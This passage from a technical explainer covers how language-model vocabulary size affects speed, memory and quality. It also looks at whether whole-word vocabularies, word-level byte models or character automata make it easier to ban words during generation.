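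### Measurements on phones and servers

The extra memory and compute are most noticeable on phones and laptops, which run small models and usually process one text at a time. Liquid AI, which develops models for such devices, wanted to add languages to its model LFM2-8B-A1B, which had a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) measured how much a larger vocabulary would slow the model down. They changed only the size of the vocabulary table and fed the model identical tokens each time, so the results do not include any time saved by shorter sequences.

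On the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a phone chip, decoding speed fell as follows. (Decoding is the stage in which the model writes its answer.) The last column gives the factor by which the number of tokens would have to fall to make up for the lost speed:

| Vocabulary | Loss of speed compared with 65K | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|
| 128K | 9% | 1.10 |
| 192K | 26% | 1.35 |
| 256K | 37% | 1.59 |

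At 256K, the chip produces 63% as many tokens per second as before, so a text must have about 1.59 times fewer tokens (1/0.63) to take the same time. Smith and colleagues chose 128K. With the new tokeniser, Thai text needed 4.0 times fewer tokens, Bengali 3.35, Vietnamese 2.59 and Hindi 2.38. For these languages, the reduction in tokens far outweighed the slower production of each token. English text needed only 1.01 times fewer tokens, and the model produced it up to 9% more slowly.

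English would not reach the break-even factor for a 256K vocabulary even if every word were a single token. English words average about 1.3 tokens in Gubler's figures for gpt-oss, so removing every split would reduce the token count by a factor of about 1.3 at most.

The added time on this chip also grew faster than the table. The first 64K additional tokens increased the time per token by about 10%, but each of the next two steps added about 25% of the original time. Smith and colleagues do not explain the jump. On an Apple M4 Max, a laptop chip, increasing the vocabulary from 65K to 128K reduced speed by 8.6% on the main processor and 7.4% on the graphics processor.

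On the phone, the larger table increased the size of LFM2-8B-A1B's model file by 2.3% but reduced its speed by 9.4%. The slowdown is so large because the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only 1.5 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters for each token.

Servers can spread the cost over many users. If a server processes several texts together, it reads the output layer once and uses it for all of them. Mittal and colleagues timed this step on an A100 with a small model whose vectors have only 512 numbers. The times are in microseconds per token:

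| Vocabulary | One text | 64 texts together | 4,096 texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 68.4 | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| 262,144 | 202.7 | 3.92 | 1.37 |
| 1,048,576 | 760.8 | 14.70 | 5.31 |

For a single text, the parts of the model other than the output layer took 667 microseconds. Combined with the average token lengths, this gives 168 microseconds per character for a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and 273 microseconds for one four times as large, an increase of 63%. Processing 64 texts together cuts the output layer's time per text to about a fiftieth. From a few hundred texts on, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights from memory, and larger groups help little.

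Mittal and colleagues conclude that a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens is most efficient for processing one text at a time, and one of about 262,000 for a server handling at least 256 texts together. The best size changes because the server reads the output layer once for all the texts, but must do part of the remaining work, such as looking back at each text's context, separately for each one. The exact values are uncertain. For 64 texts, the paper gives an optimum of 524,000 in one place and 131,000 in another, and vocabulary size matters more in a model this small than it would in a larger one.

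### Ways to reduce the cost

Engineers have found several ways to make large vocabularies cheaper, each of which reduces only some of the costs.

**Adaptive softmax** is the oldest of these and was designed for word vocabularies. Grave and colleagues proposed it in 2017. It sorts the words into groups by frequency and calculates the probability of a word in two steps:

P(word) = P(group) × P(word | group).

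The most frequent words get full-size vectors, while rarer groups get shorter ones. This example divides a million words into three groups of invented sizes:

| Group | Words | Numbers per vector | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 20,000 | 4,096 | 82 million |
| Less frequent | 180,000 | 1,024 | 184 million |
| Rare | 800,000 | 256 | 205 million |

The total falls from 4.1 billion parameters to 471 million, plus about five million to convert the model's internal state to the shorter lengths. Training is also faster, because the software computes the probabilities inside a rare group only when the next word belongs to that group.

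The disadvantage is that the model has less capacity to distinguish rare words, which are the words a word vocabulary adds. Liu and colleagues also point out that developers have to train a model with this method from the start or retrain it, and that the groups are fixed. A filter that masks words in every group, as a syllable rule would, can also undo part of the saving, because the software has to compute all the groups to rescale the probabilities exactly.

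**Computing the loss without storing the logits** solves the memory problem in training. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and at each position it is

loss = ln Σ exp(z(u)) − z(correct token).

The formula uses the logit of the correct token and one sum over all the others, so the logits are not all needed at the same time. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) presented a method called Cut Cross-Entropy in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*. It computes the logits in small blocks in the chip's fast internal memory, adds each block to a running sum and then discards the block. It computes the logits again when the training software needs them to adjust the weights.

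Without Cut Cross-Entropy, the stored values for the vocabulary took up 40% of the training memory for Phi 3.5 Mini (a vocabulary of 32,064 tokens), 65% for Llama 3 8B (128,000) and 89% for Gemma 2 2B (256,128). For Gemma 2 2B, the method reduced the memory for the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) describes a similar method, which also stores the largest logit so far to keep the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent.

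With either method, the 131 GB of logits for a million words would no longer be an obstacle. The tables would be as large as before, though, and the chip would still have to multiply the internal state by every output vector.

**Scoring only part of the vocabulary** reduces the work during generation. CSV-Decode, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, sorts similar output vectors into clusters in advance. For each cluster c, it stores the centre μ and the radius R, which is the distance from the centre to the farthest vector. If h is the model's internal state, no token in the cluster can have a logit above

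μ · h + R × ‖h‖ + b,

where b is the largest constant that the model adds to any logit in the cluster. The software computes this limit for every cluster and then the individual logits in the most promising ones. If the limits of all remaining clusters are below the best logits found so far, the top tokens are certain to be correct and the software can skip the rest.

Liu and colleagues report that this makes generation two to three times as fast with models such as Llama 2. That speedup seems too large for a complete model. Llama 2's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, and the output layer of its smallest version contains about 2% of the parameters, so skipping that layer should save about 2% of the time. The figure is more plausible for the output layer alone. The potential saving would be much larger with a vocabulary of a million words, but every vector would still have to be stored and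 trained. A strict filter would also reduce the benefit, because the software would have to search more clusters if most of the top tokens were masked.

| Method | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One table for input and output | Storage | All operations and logits |
| Adaptive softmax | Storage and operations | Less precise vectors for rare words |
| Loss without stored logits | Memory in training | Storage and operations |
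| Scoring part of the vocabulary | Operations and reads in generation | Storage and the cost of training |

Smith and colleagues at Liquid AI enlarged the vocabulary of an existing model, LFM2-8B-A1B, which none of these methods does. They continued the old tokeniser's merges, so that every new token consisted of old ones, and started each new token's vector as the average of its parts' vectors. The model's average score on eight benchmarks immediately fell from 44.7 to 38.9. Training only the new vectors on 600 billion tokens raised the score to 43.7, and training the whole model on another 400 billion raised it to 48.3. Part of the final gain probably comes from the additional training rather than the new vocabulary. A developer who wanted to add several hundred thousand words to a model would presumably need to retrain it in a similar way.

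### Which vocabulary size gives the best model

A larger vocabulary might also make a model better or worse. In the best-known study of this question, published in 2024, Tao and colleagues trained models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters and concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies.

Their argument starts from the number of operations needed for training:

C ≈ 6 × (N + Vd) × H × f(V).

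N is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, H the number of characters in the training text and f(V) the average number of tokens per character. When V is small, increasing it shortens the text considerably, so the model can learn from more text with the same compute. Once V is large, increasing it further hardly shortens the text, while Vd keeps growing and many tokens are too rare for the model to learn well. The best V lies between these extremes and increases with N.

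Tao and colleagues estimated that the number of vocabulary parameters should grow with N to the power of about 0.83. Since the vectors also become longer, V itself grows more slowly. They used three methods, which predicted these sizes:

| Other parameters | Predicted best V |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 37,000–43,000 |
| 7 billion | 60,000–67,000 |
| 70 billion | 212,000–231,000 |
| 300 billion | 356,000–389,000 |

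According to these predictions, Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. Tao and colleagues also tested a model with about three billion parameters. Increasing its vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens raised its score on a set of school science questions from 29.1 to 32.0 with the same amount of training compute.

Later work has weakened this result. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the published code for the third method mistakenly divided V by 1,000 before calculating the number of tokens. Correcting this lowers the predicted optimum for a model with three billion parameters from 35,000 to about 20,000. However, any optimum between 10,000 and 64,000 fits the data almost equally well, so the best size cannot be determined from them.

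A model's average error per token is not comparable between vocabularies, because the tokens differ. Tao and colleagues therefore compared each model with a simple model based only on how frequent each token is. They justified this measure by its 0.989 correlation with bits per character, the number of bits the model uses to encode a character of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that the correlation exists mainly because larger models do better on both measures. It fell to 0.057 once they removed the effect of model size. By bits per character, models of every size did best with the largest vocabulary Tao and colleagues had used, which had 96,256 tokens.

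Addressing the two criticisms has opposite effects, since correcting the code makes the best vocabulary smaller and changing the measure makes it larger. Bits per character also favours some vocabularies over others, even when the model is untrained. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 tokenisers with 64,000 to 200,000 tokens and found only a weak relation between bits per byte and performance on tasks such as maths and programming.

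Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, contradict the idea that larger models benefit from ever larger vocabularies. They varied the average number of bytes per token rather than vocabulary size, training 988 models that group bytes into units of adjustable length and 320 with conventional tokenisers. For English, the best average in the first group fell slowly, from 3.69 to 3.33 bytes per token, as training compute increased twentyfold.

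The conventional tokenisers showed the same trend. Limisiewicz and colleagues disabled 90% of the vocabulary of Llama 3's tokeniser, which reduced the average token length from 4.57 bytes to 3.71. The full vocabulary did better in small training runs, but in the largest run the reduced one did slightly better, with 0.8466 bits per byte against 0.8479. They suspect that shorter tokens help because the model does more computation for the same text. Longer tokens still reduce the computation needed to run a trained model.

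Other studies also found little effect on quality. In Mittal and colleagues' largest models (1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters), a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens was 0.9% better than one of 16,384 and 0.7% better than one of 262,144, although they trained each model only briefly. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that increasing an Arabic tokeniser's vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens clearly reduced the number of tokens per word but did not necessarily improve the model's results. However, Schaeffer and Koyejo cite experiments by Takase and colleagues (2025) that found larger vocabularies led to higher scores.

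In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) found that every common English word is a single token once the vocabulary reaches about 24,000 entries. Beyond that size, larger vocabularies mainly improved the prediction of the most frequent words and did little for rare ones. Nearly all the words a developer would add to complete a whole-word vocabulary are rare, so there is little reason to expect them to improve the model.

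### Vocabulary sizes since 2022

In 2022, Roush and colleagues stated that vocabulary sizes had stayed constant. This was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which both have 50,257 tokens, but it is no longer true in general:

| Model | Year | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 50,257 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 128,256 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200,019 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 2025 | 131,000 |
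| Qwen3 | 2025 | 151,000 |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | 200,019 |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 262,000 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 2025 | 65,536 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 2026 | 128,000 |

Llama's vocabulary quadrupled in one generation, and Gemma 3's is more than five times the size of GPT-2's. Gemma 3's vocabulary has almost as many tokens as Transformer-XL's had words, so a vocabulary of that size is practical.

Developers have used much of the added vocabulary for languages other than English. In a comparison by Smith and colleagues, Gemma 3's tokeniser used less than a quarter as many tokens as LFM2's for a Hindi sample, but just as many for an English one.

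## Whether a vocabulary of whole words would solve the problem

Large models can handle vocabularies of a few hundred thousand tokens, so size alone does not rule out the word-level tokenisers that Roush and colleagues advocated in 2022. They pointed to Transformer-XL, whose tokeniser has one token for each listed word and no word pieces, and argued that it avoids the problems their filters have with subwords. They urged researchers not to abandon word tokenisers. Failing that, they wanted subword tokenisers to mark whether a token is a whole word or part of one.

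A vocabulary of whole words would solve the problem for words on the list, but words not on it raise difficulties. If "matron" is a single token and the model has no other way to write it, software can check its length, syllables and rhymes before the model chooses it. Any rule about individual words can then be checked one token at a time. A developer could look up each of the list's 267,735 entries once in a pronouncing dictionary and mask the ones that fail.

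### Transformer-XL and WikiText-103

In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) presented a way for a language model to use text from further back. The model processes text in segments and stores its internal states for each segment to use when processing the next. This works with any kind of token, and the paper includes versions that write single characters. The word list came from WikiText-103, one of the model's training datasets.

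*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) introduced WikiText-103, a dataset of about 103 million words from 28,475 Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". The dataset keeps capital letters, so "Time" and "time" are separate entries. It splits large numbers, so "8,600" becomes "8", a separator and "600". It replaces every word that occurs fewer than three times with a single unknown-word token, which makes up 0.4% of the text.

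That is a small share of the text, about 413,000 places. But each missing word appeared only once or twice, so the dataset lost between 200,000 and 400,000 different words, possibly more than it kept.

Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 18.3 on this dataset, compared with 20.5 for the previous best model. Dai and colleagues also report that it could write "relatively coherent" articles of several thousand words, with minor flaws. Later in 2019, *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* reported a perplexity of 17.1. It also cites a model with eight billion parameters, trained on far more text, that reached 10.7, although that text may have included some of the test articles.

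These scores count the unknown-word token as a correct answer wherever it replaces a word. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) warns that replacing more words this way artificially improves perplexity while making the model less useful. At 0.4% the effect is probably small, but with a shorter list or another language it could be large.

### How many words a list would need

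A longer text contains more different words, although the number grows more slowly than the text. Heaps' law describes this growth as

D(n) = K × n^β,

where n is the length of the text in words, D(n) is the number of different words in it, and K and β depend on the language and the kind of text. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, measured values of β between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of more than a billion words each. At these values, ten times as much text contains 3.4 to 4.1 times as many different words.

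| Collection | Words in total | Different words | Share of these that occur once | Chance that the next word is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English books | 2.62 billion | 3.1 million | 42% | 1 in 2,000 |
| English tweets | 1.80 billion | 2.8 million | 50% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Spanish websites | 1.89 billion | 3.7 million | 51% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Spanish tweets | 1.80 billion | 4.3 million | 59% | 1 in 700 |
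| Turkish websites | 2.64 billion | 9.8 million | 53% | 1 in 500 |
| Turkish tweets | 1.80 billion | 13.3 million | 62% | 1 in 220 |

The last column estimates how often a word in more text of the same kind would be new. The standard method, used here, is to divide the number of words that occur exactly once by the total number of words in the text. Even a list of all 3.1 million distinct words in the English books would miss about one word in 2,000. A real list would have to be even longer, because Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues removed numbers and converted all text to lower case.

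Heaps' law overstates the growth for extremely long texts. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) found that the exponent falls as the collection grows. Many of the rare entries are typing errors and variant spellings that nobody would want in a model's output, but the model still has to read them in its input. If a customer mistypes a product name, a closed list replaces it with the unknown-word token, and the model cannot guess what the customer meant.

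Other studies measured how much of a text a given list misses:

| Text | Words on the list | Share of the text not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| English, Penn Treebank | 10,000 | 4.8% |
| English, WikiText-2 | 33,278 | 2.6% |
| English, WikiText-103 | 267,735 | 0.4% |
| Estonian conversations | 100,000 | 3.89% |
| Estonian conversations | 500,000 | 1.59% |
| Estonian conversations | 1.8 million | 1.01% |
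| Finnish conversations | 100,000 | 6.67% |
| Finnish conversations | 500,000 | 3.36% |
| Finnish conversations | 2.4 million | 2.31% |

The Finnish and Estonian figures come from *Automatic Speech Recognition with Very Large Conversational Finnish and Estonian Vocabularies* (2017). Making the Finnish list 24 times as long reduced the number of missing words by only about two thirds. If missing words are spread evenly, even the longest list lacks at least one word in a fifth of ten-word sentences.

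The comparison with English is somewhat unfair. The English lists were measured on the same datasets they came from, while the Finnish list was measured on new conversations. Colloquial Finnish spelling also varies as much as its pronunciation. But inflected languages have more word forms in edited text too. According to *Subword RNNLM Approximations for Out-Of-Vocabulary Keyword Search* (2020), 130 million words of Arabic from Al Jazeera's website contained about 1.4 million different words. That is roughly two to three times as many as WikiText-103 had before its rare words were removed.

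No vocabulary can list every number or name, in any language. The whole numbers below a million alone would take a million entries. WikiText-103 avoids this by splitting numbers, so even Transformer-XL writes "8,600" in pieces, and a ban on that number would run into the same trouble as a ban on "matron" in GPT-2. Programmers constantly make up names for variables and functions, and companies do the same for products, so a list from 2016 cannot contain "ChatGPT". A model limited to an old list could not write a new competitor's name, which would suit a business that wanted to keep that name out of its texts, but it could not write the names of the business's own new products either.

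### New words and byte fallback

Byte fallback would solve the problem of missing words. The tokeniser would keep the word list and add 256 tokens for single bytes, which the model could use to spell anything else. But the model could also use them to spell listed words. If the software masked the token for "online", the model could still write the word one letter at a time.

| Vocabulary | Ways to write a listed word | New words |
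|---|---|---|
| Closed word list | One | Impossible |
| Word list with byte fallback | Two | Possible |
| Subword vocabulary | Often dozens | Possible |

(The second row assumes that the tokeniser does not allow single letters to attach to a word token. Otherwise "on" followed by four letters would be a third way.)

The training data for a model with a whole-word vocabulary would spell out only the words missing from that vocabulary, so the model would normally spell out a listed word only rarely. Subword models rarely produce unusual splits for the same reason, but banning a word's usual tokens makes those splits more likely. Banning a whole-word token would likewise make the spelled-out version more likely.

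Software could block the second spelling by comparing the letters with the list of banned words as the model writes. But this check works just as well with an ordinary subword tokeniser, so a developer who writes it no longer needs a vocabulary of whole words.

Another option is to switch the byte tokens off whenever a ban applies, which makes the vocabulary a closed list again for that text. This may be acceptable for poetry, since a few hundred thousand English words are enough for most poems. It would work less well for customer-service summaries, which usually have to contain names and order numbers.

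Existing subword models can imitate a closed list of words. In a GPT-style vocabulary, the software would mask any token that starts with a letter whenever the previous token ends with one. Every word after the first would then be a single token with a leading space, and " mat" could not become "matron". The software would also need a dictionary to mask fragments that are not words. This would give a poet tens of thousands of words without a new model. However, the model would still choose " mat" in places where it would otherwise have written "matron", and would have to continue the sentence from that word.

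### How well a model learns rare words

A token's vector improves mainly when the token occurs in the training text, and some of WikiText-103's entries occur only three times. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* shows how perplexity depends on a word's frequency:

| Occurrences in training | Older network (LSTM) | Transformer-XL | Compressive Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
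| More than 10,000 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 219 | 61.2 | 55.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1,197 | 188 | 158 |
| Fewer than 100 | 9,725 | 1,123 | 937 |
| All words | 36.4 | 18.1 | 17.1 |

A perplexity of 1,123 means Transformer-XL gave the correct rare word a typical probability of about 0.09%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because rare words are hard for anyone to predict. Random guessing would have a perplexity of about 268,000, so the model had learned a good deal about when to use these words. The older network's perplexity was nearly nine times higher, so the model's design matters as well as the number of examples.

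Other experiments on WikiText-103 suggest that most words in the vocabulary occur too rarely to benefit from long vectors. *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (2018) varied the length of the model's input word vectors. Perplexity was 23.39 with 256 numbers per word and 21.23 with 64. The best versions, with perplexities of about 20, gave rarer words shorter vectors. Transformer-XL uses the same approach for its input vectors and, through adaptive softmax, for its output vectors.

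*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* addressed the problem by letting a model copy any of the preceding 100 words. On the Penn Treebank, the model relied on copying for names such as "Rosenthal", which occurred three times in the training data. Copying improved its predictions most for the rarest words. Copying helps only after the word has appeared in the text.

The objection is weaker today than it was in 2019, because models now learn from far more text. Smith and colleagues started from a model trained on 35 trillion tokens. A word that occurs three times in 103 million words would, at the same frequency, occur about a million times in 35 trillion. With that much text, a model could probably learn all 267,735 entries well. The problem would return with a list of several million words, because most of them are much rarer.

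### Forms that a ban still has to include

A word vocabulary does not record which entries are forms of the same word. "Assume", "assumes", "assumed" and "assuming" are four tokens with unrelated numbers, and each has a capitalised version. If the developer bans only "assume", the model can still write any of the others. Jon and colleagues' translation system often wrote a different form of a word in this way.

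A closed list does make these forms easier to find. The developer can search it for every entry that begins with "assum", or use a program that reduces words to their dictionary form, and know that the model can write no other forms. A subword vocabulary has no entry for some of them.

Compounds are harder. *Unsupervised Discovery of Morphemes* gives the example of "kahvinjuojallekin", a single Finnish word that means "also for the coffee drinker". Someone who bans the Finnish word for coffee may or may not want to ban this word too. A tokeniser cannot determine which, and a search for the letters "kahvi" would also match words that merely contain them.

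How a ban applies to hyphenated words depends on how the tokeniser defines a word. WikiText-103 separates hyphens from the words around them, so a ban on "red" would also cover "bright-red". A tokeniser that splits only at spaces would treat "bright-red" as a different word, so the ban would not cover it.

### Why a larger subword vocabulary still splits words

Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, only 2% fewer than Transformer-XL's. But Transformer-XL's entries are nearly all words from English articles, while Gemma 3's have to cover many languages and program code. Smith and colleagues point out that a tokeniser typically divides its vocabulary according to how much of each language its training text contains. A word from a less common language is therefore likely to be split. Gemma 2, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, needed as many tokens per English word as GPT-2, which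 had a vocabulary of 50,257. It needed more than three per Nepali word.

A vocabulary that listed every word would make a model much larger. The English books, Spanish websites and Turkish websites in Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues' study together contain up to 16.6 million different words. At the width of a typical seven-billion-parameter model, a single table of word vectors for these three languages would have about 68 billion parameters.

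Even a large vocabulary for English alone leaves some words split. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained BPE tokenisers with different vocabulary sizes on mostly English text. The average token length grew slowly beyond about 50,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, it was 4.45 bytes, compared with 4.68 bytes if every word had its own token, so the text had only about 5% more tokens than words. The words that remain split include many of the names that people want to ban.

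Even if a developer continued the merges until every word in the training text was a single token, new text would still contain new words, as Heaps' law predicts, and the tokeniser would split them. The smaller pieces would also remain in the vocabulary. In the four-word sample used earlier to explain BPE, only two of the 21 entries, "newest·" and "low·", are complete words. A model could therefore still write a listed word as many different token sequences.

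### Tokens that contain several words

Liu, Hayase and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the slow progress of BPE. They argue that spaces are a poor guide to units of meaning, since "by the way" is a single expression and the German for "spacesuit helmet" is one word, "Raumanzughelm". Their tokeniser, SuperBPE, first learns ordinary tokens and then allows merges across spaces. It splits the sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." into seven tokens, compared with 13 for BPE.

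With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, SuperBPE averaged 6.63 bytes per token, well above the limit for single words. Liu, Hayase and colleagues trained two models, one with SuperBPE and one with BPE, each with eight billion parameters and the same training compute. The SuperBPE model did better on 25 of 30 tasks and scored 43.8% on average, compared with 39.8% for the BPE model. It also needed 27% less compute to process a text. The developers of Arcee Trinity saw a similar reduction in tokens but no gain in performance, so the benefit for quality is uncertain.

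In *Faster Superword Tokenization*, Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026) made training such a tokeniser more than 600 times faster. Their program trains SuperBPE on a gigabyte of text in about ten minutes.

These tokens create a new way for a filter to miss a word. A ban on " way" does not cover a token for " by the way", so the developer has to search inside every token and mask all those that contain the word. Masking " by the way" does not block the other words in the phrase, because the model can still write " by" and " the" as separate tokens. Rules about word length and word count are harder to apply. A filter that treats " by the way" as one word would count one word of eight letters, where a reader sees three words of two or three letters.

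Tokens can also contain the end of one word and the beginning of the next. Liu, Hayase and colleagues found that this often happens if BPE ignores spaces from the start, which is one reason SuperBPE learns ordinary tokens first.

In languages written without spaces, tokens can already cross word boundaries. Liu, Hayase and colleagues note that in GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's tokenisers, a Chinese token can cover several words or even a whole sentence. A whole-word vocabulary for Chinese would first need a rule for where words begin and end.

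### Models that spell one word at a time

Some recent models treat words as units without listing them. The clearest example is the design that Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, tested at the German company Aleph Alpha. It has three parts:

1. A small encoder reads the bytes of each word and turns them into one vector.
2. A large main network processes the sequence of word vectors and produces a vector that represents its prediction for the next word.
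3. A small decoder spells the next word from this vector, one byte at a time, until it produces a special end-of-word symbol.

The finished word then goes back through the encoder, and the process repeats. The decoder chooses from only 256 symbols, so the model needs no large output layer. In the largest version, the main network has 9.2 billion parameters and the character modules have about 55 million.

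Neitemeier and colleagues compared this model with a conventional one with seven billion parameters and a 64,000-token BPE vocabulary. Both needed the same amount of compute and learned from the same 1.2 trillion bytes of English. Overall, they performed about equally well, with the word-based model doing better on nine of 17 tests and worse on eight. Four of those nine tests were versions of LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On the basic version, the word-based model scored 73.8% and the conventional model 67.9%. On a school science test, the word-based model scored 76.6% and the conventional model 79.4%.

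The word-based model had other advantages. When Neitemeier and colleagues put the questions in capital letters, the conventional model's accuracy fell three times as much as the word-based model's. When they trained a pair of smaller models further on German, the word-based one processed the text 1.9 times as fast, because the conventional model's English tokeniser broke German words into many pieces. Splitting text into words also worked better than splitting it into blocks of eight bytes, which suggests that words are useful units for the model as well as for people who write rules.

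Neitemeier and colleagues did not use the model for constrained writing, but its design suits that task well. The model can spell each word with only one byte sequence, and it can still write words it has never seen. The design therefore avoids the choice between a closed list of words and byte fallback.

A filter could check each word as soon as the decoder produces the end-of-word symbol. If the word breaks the rule, the filter deletes it and has the decoder try again. The main network does not have to run again, because its prediction depends only on the earlier words. For a six-letter word, the decoder takes seven steps, which together use about 4% as many parameters as one step of the main network.

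The permitted words would share the banned words' probability in proportion, as permitted tokens do under masking. "Mat" and "matron" could each be banned without affecting the other. If the banned words had a total probability of m, the average number of attempts per word would be 1/(1 − m), so a simple ban would add almost no computation. A strict rhyme rule that only one word in 1,000 satisfies would take about 1,000 attempts, equivalent to about 40 steps of the main network.

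The filter would still have to remove punctuation before comparing words, because the model cuts text only at spaces and so treats "time", "time," and "(time" as different words. The list of banned words would also need separate entries for inflected forms and deliberate misspellings such as "t1me". Neitemeier and colleagues acknowledge that cutting at spaces does not suit Chinese, mathematics or code, but they report promising results with a different rule based on the Unicode standard.

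Few developers use such models, which is the main obstacle. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) lists several related designs, including SpaceByte, which adds extra computation near likely word boundaries, but still describes fixed subword tokenisers as the norm. A developer who wants to control an existing model cannot simply switch it to this design, because the whole network has to be trained on word vectors.

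### Whether an end-of-word marker would be enough

Roush and colleagues' second proposal was to mark tokens as whole words or parts of words. The Finnish speech recogniser from 2017 had a complete version of such a system. It put a plus sign on each side of a piece where the word continued, so it wrote "luentokalvoja" (lecture slides) as "luento+", "+kalvo+" and "+ja". The piece "kalvo" could have up to four tokens:

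| Token | Position in the word |
|---|---|
| kalvo | The whole word |
| kalvo+ | The beginning |
| +kalvo+ | The middle |
| +kalvo | The end |

With these marks, software can ban "kalvo" as a word without affecting compounds that contain it, and can tell immediately when a word is complete.

The marks do not help with a banned word made of several tokens. If the tokeniser splits "matron" into "mat+" and "+ron", masking "+ron" would also block "patron" whenever it ends in the same token. The marks also do not stop the model from writing the banned word with other pieces, such as "ma+" and "+tron". To catch every version, the software has to join the pieces of the current word and compare the result with the banned word.

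Once the filter does this, the markers add little. GPT-style tokens already show where a word begins, and the next token shows whether it has ended. A marker saves the filter from checking the next token, but it can require up to four vocabulary entries for each piece.

The end symbol in Neitemeier and colleagues' model is more useful because everything before it is a single sequence of bytes. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a small model that also writes bytes but adds a symbol wherever a conventional tokeniser would end a token. With enough training, it outperforms a comparable model that writes ordinary tokens. But its symbol can appear in the middle of a word, such as after "mat" in "matron", and the same word can be written with the symbol in different places. A filter would therefore have to ignore the symbol and find the end of the word some other way.

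## Checking the characters that tokens spell

A filter that has to join the pieces of a word can do so before the model chooses a token instead of afterwards. The developer states the rule in characters, and at every step the software checks which tokens would keep the text within the rule. This requires no change to the model or its tokeniser.

### An automaton for the word "cat"

The usual tool for this is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one character at a time. Each character moves the machine to a new state or leaves it where it is, and the current state is all that it remembers. For the rule "the word cat does not appear", five states are enough:

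| State | What the machine has read |
|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet, or a space |
| c | A word that so far consists of "c" |
| ca | A word that so far consists of "ca" |
| cat | A word that so far consists of "cat" |
| Other | Part of a word that can no longer be "cat" |

Any letter that departs from the banned word leads to "Other", where the machine stays until the next space. A space leads back to "Start" from every state except "cat". There it would complete the banned word, so the machine has no move for it. The text can't end in that state either. (The example ignores capitals and punctuation. A comma or a full stop would behave like a space.)

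Suppose that the model has ten tokens, one of which ends the text. To find out whether a token is allowed, the software runs its characters through the machine from the current state. From state "c", the token "at" leads through "ca" to "cat", which is permitted. From state "cat", the token " cat" fails at its first character, the space. The table shows where each token leads:

| Token | From Start | From c | From ca | From cat | From Other |
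|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "c" | c | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| "a" | Other | ca | Other | Other | Other |
| "t" | Other | Other | cat | Other | Other |
| "s" | Other | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| "ca" | ca | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| "at" | Other | cat | Other | Other | Other |
| "cat" | cat | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| space | Start | Start | Start | **masked** | Start |
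| " cat" | cat | cat | cat | **masked** | cat |
| end of text | allowed | allowed | allowed | **masked** | allowed |

Each column is the mask for one state. Four of the masks allow all ten tokens, and the mask for "cat" removes three.

The model can spell "cat" in four ways with this vocabulary:

| Split | States |
|---|---|
| cat | Start → cat |
| ca + t | Start → ca → cat |
| c + at | Start → c → cat |
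| c + a + t | Start → c → ca → cat |

All four end in the same state, so the model can't finish the word whichever split it chooses. At most one of them is canonical, and the software does not need to know which. This holds for any rule and any vocabulary, because the state depends only on the characters. If δ(q, x) is the state that the machine reaches from state q after reading the text x, then

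δ(q, xy) = δ(δ(q, x), y),

so it makes no difference where one token ends and the next begins.

The machine also does not over-block as a token ban does. The model can write "cats", because the "s" moves the machine from "cat" to "Other", and it can write "scat", because the machine is already in "Other" after the first letter. If the vocabulary had a SuperBPE token such as " the cat sat", the software would mask it in every state, and the developer would not have to look for it.

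### Other rules as automata

Many of the rules that defeat a token filter need only a small machine:

| Rule | What the state records | States |
|---|---|---|
| Never write "cat" | How much of "cat" the word matches | 5 |
| No word above five letters | Letters in the current word | 6 |
| An "a" in every word | Between words, or in a word with or without an "a" | 3 |
| Exactly ten words | Words so far, and whether the last one has ended | 21 |
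| Only words of two syllables | Position in a dictionary of such words | Many thousands |

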